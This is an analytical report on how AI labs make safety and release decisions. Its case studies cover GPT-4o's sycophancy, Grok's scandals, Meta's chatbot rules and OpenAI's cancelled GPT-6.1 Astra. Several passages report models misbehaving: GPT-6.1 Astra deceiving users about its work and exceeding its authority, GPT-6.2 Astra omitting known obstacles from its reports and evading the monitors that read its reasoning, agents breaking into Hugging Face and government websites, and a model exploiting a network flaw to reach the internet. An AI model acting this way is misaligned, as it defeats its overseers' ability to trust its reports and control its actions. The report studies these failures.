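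Outsiders can't settle this without seeing OpenAI's evidence. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who gives away its designs, even if that person also works on safety. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of public criticism from these employees. Korbak had recently posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). But OpenAI has published no details that would let anyone check its account, and it dismissed three prominent advocates of outside oversight at once.

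The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outside researchers, whichever side is right. Staff who don't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may decide to avoid them all. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He isn't a neutral witness, but such fear would be a sensible reaction to a colleague being dismissed for an unspecified offence.

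OpenAI's secrecy is easier to understand in a race, because a rival could copy a design that gave the company its lead. Secrecy may reduce some of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe, since teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for competitors to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. Balesni was trying to arrange such an agreement, and he could hardly do it without talking to people outside OpenAI.

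In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Two disputed cases don't prove that OpenAI has a policy of punishing critics, but employees have to decide how to act without knowing whether it does.

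### What departing employees can tell us

Jan Leike made the most specific accusation when he resigned in May 2024. He said that OpenAI had broken a public commitment to give his team computing power, as *OpenAI exodus* recounts, and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The accusation about computing power is better evidence than a general complaint about culture, because OpenAI could rebut it by publishing how much the team received. Goldman and Kahn also noted that Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team and left the same week, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. One of them may have been wrong, or they may have been describing different parts of the company.

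Leike's account fits a pattern that Platformer describes at other technology companies. Executives set up a team to study the harm their products could do, then lose interest as commercial pressures grow and gradually cut its funding. Employees complain in public, then the company breaks up the team and says its work is now everybody's responsibility. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team when he left and moved its work into broader research.

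In February 2026, Scripps News reported that safety researchers had left both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, explained in *The New York Times* that she resigned because she objected to advertising in ChatGPT and feared that the income from it would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. Her warning was a prediction, and it concerned the manipulation of users rather than the loss of control over AI. Still, her argument about incentives was clearer than that of Mrinank Sharma, whose letter did not say exactly why he was leaving Anthropic.

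People who resign in protest aren't a representative sample of AI developers. Their letters can be good evidence of what goes wrong at AI companies, but they could make discontent look either more or less common than it is. Employees who are satisfied with their company's safety work have little reason to leave over it or write to a newspaper, and some unhappy employees can't afford to resign.

The Axios report of November 2026 partly avoids this problem, because Mills spoke to people who still worked at the companies. Researchers and other employees told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. This disagreement about the remedy makes the report more credible, because the employees don't seem to be repeating an agreed message.

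But Mills' sources are anonymous and may be the employees most eager to talk to a reporter. She had more than two dozen, some of them outside OpenAI and Anthropic, and these companies employ thousands. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios report includes no response from executives to the specific charge about profits. The sources also described fears about what executives will do rather than actions they had witnessed.

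Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the American government to slow AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. If so, they were a small minority, though far more people than the few who have resigned. Some other employees may have agreed with the petition but not wanted their employer to see their names on it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

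Anthropic gave the race model an unusually direct test in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that earlier versions set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require. If its models became more capable before those safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original commitment quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

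Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Mentat, *The pause Anthropic deleted*, 2026). Anthropic now expects to hold back only if its leaders decide that it has a significant lead over its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is serious.

The first condition closely matches the result that Armstrong and colleagues derived in 2013. In their model of a race, the leader's safety level rises with the size of its lead, and a team with no lead takes no precautions.

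Anthropic's reason doesn't require selfishness. In the earlier example, the weaker team took no precautions and was certain to cause a disaster if it won. The stronger team could beat it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. Even a team that cared only about avoiding disaster would do so, because a nearly 20% chance of safety is better than none.

This reasoning depends on the rival being that reckless. If the rival would have chosen a safety level of 0.5, the stronger team could have stepped aside and left the world with a 50% chance of a safe outcome instead of 20%. Each developer has to judge how careless its competitors are, and it has a financial interest in judging them harshly. Two companies that each believe they are the responsible one could race as hard as two that care only about money.

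Anthropic's supporters deny that it broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at the company, points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but concedes that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a stronger impression. A critic replied on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If he is right, some employees may have joined or stayed because of a promise that was weaker than they thought.

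*The Wall Street Journal* attributed the change to competition. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called this an oversimplification but not wrong. Anthropic itself cited what its competitors would do, so competition clearly mattered, whether the company worried more about losing customers or about which competitors would gain them.

Still, a change to a written policy doesn't prove that Anthropic took fewer precautions afterwards. Proving that would require finding a model that Anthropic trained under the new policy but would have had to pause under the old one. There is some evidence against it, since an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security work. The race model correctly predicts that a developer without a clear lead won't keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage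 if its competitors don't do the same, but it doesn't easily explain why such a developer would delay training for security work.

### Can speed and safety go together?

After Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that rapid development and safety do not necessarily conflict, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). He promised that the company would not speed up training or deployment until it was confident enough in its models' safety, and that it would resist pressure from business and politicians.

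If he is right, the race model's basic equation is wrong, because precautions don't always reduce a team's score. For example, a coding assistant that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, and better monitoring can save a developer from the weeks of disruption that follow an incident like the Hugging Face attack. Even Strümke and colleagues grant that ethical development is sometimes a commercial advantage, though they say it is sometimes a clear disadvantage.

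Speed and safety are most likely to be compatible when customers can notice a fault. A customer will soon stop paying for an assistant that deletes files, but can't tell whether its developer spent an extra three months checking it for hidden deception. Those three months may bring in no money, and a competitor could use them to launch first.

Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down so that researchers could develop effective safeguards. That is consistent with his later claim, since a company can move quickly and safely only up to some speed. But the call suggests that he thought the industry was already near or past that speed.

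It isn't clear yet whether investors reward caution. On the day of the Axios report, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial sale price for the first time in trading before the market opened, according to IBTimes UK. Some investors may have worried that the company's models were unsafe, and others that it would be too careful to release them. The first worry would push Anthropic towards caution and the second towards haste, but one morning's share price isn't enough to show which was behind the fall.

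Amodei's promise is also harder for outsiders to check than the pledge his company dropped. The old policy tied a pause to safeguards that Anthropic had described in advance, so outsiders could argue about whether the company had met them. Under the new promise, Anthropic's executives decide how much confidence is enough, and they also know what a delay would cost the company.

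## What do actual release decisions show?

Outsiders can't observe how frontier developers decide to release a model, so they rely on official explanations, leaked documents and interviews, most of which appear only after something has gone wrong. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to examine who knew about the problem, what evidence they had, who could have stopped the release and what incentives favored going ahead. Three became public scandals, and in the fourth OpenAI cancelled the launch.

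Cases like these help us understand how clever people at a company can make a bad decision about a problem that some of them have already discussed. We can't use them to estimate how often release decisions go wrong, because sensible decisions to release harmless models don't make the news.

### OpenAI's flattering chatbot

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and it began to agree with users far too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually frank account that OpenAI published a week after the release.

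When OpenAI refines a model with reinforcement learning, it combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

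Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on questions about maths, coding and general behaviour. Safety tests mostly measured whether malicious users could get dangerous help. Experienced staff also chatted with the model at length, a step they informally call a "vibe check". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

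The model did well on the test questions, and users seemed happy with it. Only the expert testers raised doubts. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague impression, and it decided to release the model.

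OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and all users had it by Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of this work had become part of the release process. The risk was also known in the wider field. In 2023 a team at Anthropic led by Mrinank Sharma, whose resignation letter made news in 2026, had shown that people rating a model's answers sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. A company that adds a reward for pleasing users should therefore expect some sycophancy.

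The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged the test partly by them too. Safety engineers would call this a common-cause failure. The mistaken belief that people like what is good for them both caused the fault and disabled one of the checks that should have found it.

OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel that an update is slightly off. If they feel that way about half of all updates, and most of those turn out fine, their unease was a weak reason to cancel this one, even if it looks justified in hindsight. But OpenAI framed the choice too narrowly, as one between launching the update and withholding it because of a few subjective remarks. It could have asked the testers to spend another week working out what was bothering them. The delay would have done little harm, since the company had made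 five major updates to the model in a year and expected this one to be so subtle that it didn't announce it.

The testers couldn't insist on that week, however. A failed test for malicious use could block a launch, but OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) mostly to track progress, and an odd personality couldn't block a launch. The company promised afterwards to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when nobody can measure it. OpenAI says only that "we" decided to go ahead, so outsiders don't know whether the people who decided had talked to the uneasy testers or had read one line about them in a summary.

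OpenAI says it launched the model because the users who tried it liked it. It doesn't mention a deadline or a rival, though a company has little reason to volunteer this. It may not have needed pressure from either, since customer approval gives managers a reason to ship a product even if no one is greedy or in a hurry.

Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly say that real use exposed the fault within days and that OpenAI fixed it quickly. But the company learned about it from an enormous number of people at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in 100,000 of them was close to a decision that a flattering chatbot could tip the wrong way, that would be 5,000 people, though this rate is invented and nobody knows the real one. A newspaper article about users whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling" later prompted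 Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the episode. It would be very hard, though, to show how much harm came from these few days and how much from chatbots in general.

### Grok's three scandals

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X for hours. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologised four days later. It blamed a change to the software around the model, not the model itself, and said the change had been live for 16 hours. The change had included instructions that told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. Some of the posts it was answering came from extremists, and Grok reflected their tone. Musk's own explanation was that Grok had been too eager to please. That is much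 the same fault as GPT-4o's, with a worse crowd to please.

xAI had good reason to know that a few lines of instructions could do this. In May 2025 Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about other things. The company blamed an employee's unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. It promised to review such changes properly in future and to set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock. Less than two months later, either nobody tried the new instructions on a sample of nasty posts, or somebody did and let them through anyway. xAI's apology explained how the failure had arisen but not what testing had come before it.

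xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after the antisemitic posts, without a system card. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Both worked for competitors, but they were right that other leading developers usually published something about their testing. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published the card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

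Because Grok 4's system card was late, nobody outside xAI could check for six weeks what the company had looked for or how well the model had done, though the delay itself didn't make the model more dangerous. If Hendrycks was right, xAI already had most of the information and only needed to write it up, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the delay. xAI probably considered the card less urgent than the launch, but it has never been very open about how it makes such decisions.

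The third scandal harmed the most people, and xAI had the most warning of it. In August 2025 it released an image and video generator with a setting called "spicy". A reporter for The Verge found almost immediately that it would make topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. A coalition of consumer groups asked American regulators to investigate. In late December, X made it easy to edit any photograph on the site by asking Grok. Huge numbers of people used this to undress women in photographs, or put them in tiny bikinis, without their consent, and some of the pictures were of children.

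The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, examined a sample of the images and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group has a quarrel with the company, and its definition of "sexualised" included some pictures that a court might not call illegal, but even a tenth of that total would be appalling.

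*The Washington Post* reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. A larger team might not have prevented the scandal. According to CNN, Musk had told staff at a meeting shortly beforehand that he was unhappy about restrictions on the image generator, and three safety staff announced around the same time that they were leaving. CNN's source for the meeting was anonymous, and the timing of the departures may have been a coincidence. But if CNN's report is right, Musk thought Grok had too many safeguards, and a safety team of any size was unlikely to overrule the company's owner.

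When journalists asked xAI for comment, they often received an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal pictures would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded them. On 9 January 2026, X restricted Grok's image feature to paying subscribers. About five days later, it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, but reporters could still sometimes get around the new restrictions. A reliable filter was probably hard to build, but xAI could have protected people in December by waiting to launch the feature.

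xAI faced much more outside pressure in January than it had in the summer. A few days after the "MechaHitler" posts, the US Department of Defense awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, as it did to three competitors. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. xAI had had clear evidence since August that its tools would sexualise real people, but it acted decisively only when ignoring that evidence threatened to become expensive.

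### Meta's rules and its chief ethicist

A lack of specialist staff is a poor explanation for what happened at Meta. In August 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described a Meta internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

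Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, produce false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reported that a bot could compliment a child's appearance as long as it did not directly sexualise the child. Someone had evidently considered where to draw the line, which makes it harder to dismiss the passage as a mistake.

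Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them, and it now says they were inconsistent with its policies.

This story is discouraging for anyone who hopes that ethicists will make AI companies behave better, but an ethicist might approve a 200-page document for several reasons. The ethicist may have read the passage and thought it acceptable, in which case the company had somebody with the title but not the judgement. The ethicist may equally have been busy and missed the passage while skimming, or have argued against it, lost, and approved the document anyway. Better ethics training would help only in the first case. The ethicist would need more time to review the document in the second case and a veto in the third.

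Sensible people might have agreed to the document because it set the outer limit of what Meta would tolerate. It says that the standards don't necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" behaviour. Social networks usually write rules for their users this way, and tolerance has some merit there because deleting a post silences a person. But a company silences nobody when it trains its own chatbot not to flirt with children. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, drew a similar distinction between a company letting a user post troubling material and producing it itself.

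If that is what happened, Meta's staff had plenty of expertise that looked relevant and applied it to the wrong problem. Labs that want to borrow safety expertise from older industries could make the same mistake, since a habit that works well in one setting can do harm in another. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most people don't need any theory of content moderation to object to a chatbot that romances an eight-year-old.

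Meta also had a reason to want permissive rules. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had told staff to make the chatbots as engaging as possible after more cautious versions seemed "boring", according to a Reuters report cited in *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*. Meta did not comment on his role. Such an instruction doesn't tell anyone to endanger children, but it means that employees who propose stricter rules, unlike those who propose looser ones, can expect to be asked whether the change will make the product duller.

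Meta had also received outside warnings. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg about the company's AI chatbots in September 2023. Common Dreams noted that ParentsTogether Action, a children's group, had issued an advisory about the dangers of Meta's chatbot four months before the Reuters story. In a new letter, Markey's office accused the company of not changing its rules until Reuters published them. That is slightly unfair, since Meta had removed the worst passages by the time the story came out. But Meta removed them within a couple of weeks of a journalist's questions, without any new research, so it clearly had the knowledge and power to remove them earlier.

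The document shows what Meta permitted its chatbots to do, but not what they did or how often. Training a chatbot consistently requires written rules with awkward examples, because contractors can't follow a principle as vague as "be appropriate". Meta was unlucky in that respect, since a company that left these decisions to each contractor might have ended up with an equally bad chatbot but no document to leak.

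### A launch that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had intended to launch in October. The decision followed concerns its own researchers raised during testing. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carried a report from *The Wall Street Journal*, called this a rare case of a major developer cancelling a launch for safety reasons.

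The model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also more deceptive and more likely to exceed its authority. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it was more likely to continue without asking permission or to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

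Part of the trouble is that two of OpenAI's goals conflict. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. If you ask for a table at a restaurant that is full, a lazy assistant tells you so, while a very persistent one logs into your friend's account and takes his table. Training a model to overcome obstacles makes it more useful, but some obstacles are limits it should respect. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but worse at recognizing those limits.

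OpenAI was in a much better position to stop this launch than it had been with GPT-4o, when it had to weigh testers' vague unease against good test results. This time it had tests for the faults in question, and the results were bad. After the sycophancy episode, the company had promised to treat deception and other bad behaviour as reasons to block a launch, and seventeen months later deception helped to block one. This is evidence that a developer can learn from a failure, though outside pressure probably made the promise easier to keep.

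OpenAI was under public and political pressure when it announced the delay of a model known to mislead people about its own work. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before the announcement, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also apologised to Australia for its slow response to one such incident. AI executives were to meet President Trump the next day, and a Senate subcommittee had planned a hearing on rogue AI for later that week. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety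 Failures*.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to go ahead. Its annual conference for software developers was the next day, and it had launched new products at past conferences. Anthropic released a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, the day OpenAI announced its decision. So OpenAI gave up something of value, but we can't tell from this case whether it would have done the same at a quieter time, without public scrutiny.

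It is also unclear how strict the release standard was. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had described as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. But on the day of the cancellation, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a study in which GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often than its two predecessors. In simulations it launched unprompted cyberattacks at significantly higher rates, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). The two findings may come from different tests, so both could be true. Still, if GPT-6 Astra was already too prone to launching attacks, its behaviour was an odd choice of minimum standard, and customers were already using that model.

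OpenAI planned to keep the model underlying the cancelled release and train it further, Asianet Newsable reported. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The launch came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

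The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But according to the system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. For example, if it couldn't open three of the twenty files it was asked to check, it might report on the other seventeen without mentioning the three. This is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. For this reason, thezvi suspects that a similar score from a newer model may hide worse behaviour.

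Perhaps GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions are much milder than the deception that stopped the release of its predecessor. OpenAI did publish the finding, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", so its testers were evidently looking for the problem. But when Jain explained the September decision, he gave no scores and didn't say what score would have been good enough. If the standard had changed between September and November, outsiders couldn't have known.

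The public also doesn't know who made the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from training to internal use and another before it reaches the public. The Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. From this description, the public can't tell whether a safety reviewer stopped GPT-6.1 Astra over the objections of people who wanted to sell it or executives had already decided that launching it would be foolish. Only the first case would show that the company's reviewers can block a launch.

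### Which explanation fits each case?

The record is good enough to rule out simple ignorance as the explanation in most of these cases. It is least informative about who had authority, because companies sometimes explain what went wrong with a product but almost never say who objected, who overruled them or whether anyone was afraid to speak. The table lists Grok's three scandals separately because they seem to have had different causes, and it includes GPT-6.1 Astra as a case in which the usual obstacles to caution were weak or absent.

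| Case | Lack of knowledge | Incentives to ignore it | Lack of authority | Where the public record is too thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Partly. Staff knew about sycophancy but had no test for it | Probably. Users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts | Yes. The testers' doubts could not block a launch | Who decided, and how often testers raise such doubts |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Possibly, though the May incident was a clear warning | Possibly. xAI wanted engaging replies | Cannot be assigned | What testing xAI did, and who approved the instructions |
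| Grok 4's late system card | Unlikely, if xAI had tested the model as its adviser said | Probably. The launch came first | Cannot be assigned | Why the card took six weeks |
| Grok's sexualised images | No. The danger had been public since August | Yes. xAI tightened the rules under outside pressure | Probably, if CNN's account of Musk's views is right | Whether any staff tried to stop the December feature |
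| Meta's chatbot rules | No, as far as romantic talk with children is concerned | Probably. Executives wanted less "boring" chatbots | Cannot be assigned | What the chief ethicist read, and whether they objected |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (not released) | No. Tests found the faults | They pointed both ways | No. Somebody was able to stop the launch | Who stopped it, and what score would have been good enough |

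## How have the labs responded?

Technology companies have often responded to worries about their products by hiring people to study the harm those products might do, and have often let those people go a few years later.

### Ethics teams that came and went

In 2020 Google had one of the best-known AI ethics teams. That December one of its two leaders, Timnit Gebru, left in a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google dismissed the other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of breaking its security rules. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, though it kept a separate office that sets its responsible AI policies. Meta broke up its responsible AI team that November and moved most of its members to generative AI.

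OpenAI's teams have been similarly short-lived. The company dissolved Jan Leike's superalignment team in May 2024. By February 2026 it had also dissolved a seven-person mission alignment team, created in 2024 to keep AGI development in line with the company's aim of benefiting humanity, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk team, Preparedness, in July 2026, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI says the team still exists.

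A company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere. When OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in 2026, the company placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. OpenAI's chief research officer argued that this would give safety engineers a much earlier say in design and launch decisions, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. He may be right, since a tester who first sees a model the week before launch can't change much. But one executive is now responsible for both research and safety, an arrangement that nuclear plants and airlines try to avoid.

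A 2019 interview study by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd helps explain why ethics teams rarely had much power over launches. It describes "ethics owners", the people responsible for ethical questions inside technology companies. They had to work within beliefs the industry already held, such as that clever engineers can sort out ethics for themselves, that ethical problems have technical fixes, and that the market limits what a company can afford to do. An ethics owner who accepts these beliefs will find it much harder to persuade colleagues not to build a product than to persuade them to adopt a new checklist.

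In 2023 Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues found more practical obstacles. Their interviewees worked in companies organised around product launches, so concerns that might delay a launch were unwelcome. Managers judged work by numbers, and a prevented scandal is much harder to measure than a 2% increase in sales from a new button. Frequent reorganisations also separated ethics workers from the colleagues who knew and trusted them. People who raised problems took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

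AI companies hired people with the ethics and safety knowledge their developers lacked, but put them in roles where incentives and a lack of authority made that knowledge easy to ignore.

### Who can stop a launch now?

The leading labs have since written down who reviews a dangerous model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. It can recommend approving a launch or ask for more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's announcement of the framework says the company's top leadership makes the final decision, so it can reject the group's advice. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI developers, urges OpenAI to end leadership's power to overrule the group.

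OpenAI announced in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, could delay a release until the model met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. The committee answers to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, so its members don't owe their positions to the executives who want to launch models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says that state attorneys general secured commitments from OpenAI on safety decisions when the company restructured. The group says safety decisions are the one narrow area where the non-profit kept total control.

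On paper, somebody outside management can say no, but board members can act only on what employees tell them. In the days before the Hugging Face attack, even the leaders handling a security incident didn't know about the agents' message board, so the board committee had little chance of hearing about it.

The framework also covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks models' abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A chatbot could therefore pass its checks even if it flattered unhappy people into bad decisions.

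OpenAI can also change its own rules. If a model reaches the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, it concluded that Astra might have reached that level. It paused some of the work and said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. There is nothing wrong with updating an old document, and OpenAI said it was making its safeguards tougher, but the framework's limits are less binding if OpenAI can change them.

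Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final say to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that co-founder Jared Kaplan took in 2024. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause, but the company's leaders still judge whether the conditions for holding back apply. They answer to a board, and Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company, to choose most of its directors. The trust could in theory remove directors who let an executive ignore a danger, but that would be a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

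Google DeepMind refers serious risks to internal governance bodies. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which of these bodies, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. It recommends that the company appoint an executive risk officer and specify who decides.

These arrangements address the lack of authority, and OpenAI's board committee goes furthest. But at all three companies, the people who first see a model's faults can only report their concerns to their superiors.

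### Clinicians, philosophers and compulsory courses

The labs have also brought in people with knowledge that machine learning researchers lack. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 mental-health clinicians to improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. It claimed that this had reduced answers that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. OpenAI set the standards and did the measuring itself, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. When clinicians compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's, they found 39–52% fewer bad ones. The clinicians agreed with each other about which answers were bad only 71–77% of the time.

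This is about the best evidence for the view that developers simply lacked knowledge. Psychiatrists already knew a lot about how to talk to people with delusions, and the model seems to have improved once OpenAI consulted them. But hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT by then, and OpenAI could have consulted them earlier.

OpenAI also formed an eight-member expert council on well-being and AI that month. The council advises the company, which says it remains responsible for its own decisions, so the council has no veto.

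At Anthropic, philosophers work on the model itself. One of them, Amanda Askell, led the writing of Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have. Anthropic uses the document in training. A philosopher who does this work has far more influence over the product than an ethics owner with a checklist, because she helps decide what the model learns to value.

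Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026 with an absolute ban on helping to make chemical or biological weapons. A few weeks later, as Tech Brew pointed out, the company reported that its latest model showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse", including support for chemical weapons development. It takes no special training in ethics to see that a chatbot shouldn't help people make nerve gas, but nobody yet has the expertise to make a model obey that rule reliably.

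Ordinary staff mostly get courses. Microsoft reported that 99% of its employees completed its 2023 training on business conduct, which included a module on responsible AI. That figure is not evidence that employees remembered the module or built safer products. To find out whether its training worked, a company would have to test what employees did afterwards. Frontier developers publish little about what their staff learn.

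### Stopping work

OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced models several times in 2026. Such pauses are better evidence of seriousness than a course or a council, because they delay a company's work and cost it money.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how staff tried out a model that could work for long periods on difficult problems. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design better tests. This is the most defensible form of iterative deployment, because a small number of employees found the faults before the public did.

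A larger pause followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and ran smaller experiments first to check its safeguards. The new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. Glaese told reporters that staff would have to pause their work for "as long as it takes to get there" if it did not yet meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

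On 20 September a research model in training found a mistake in OpenAI's network settings and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI says its Control Room system can now stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the research team has built its own off switch.

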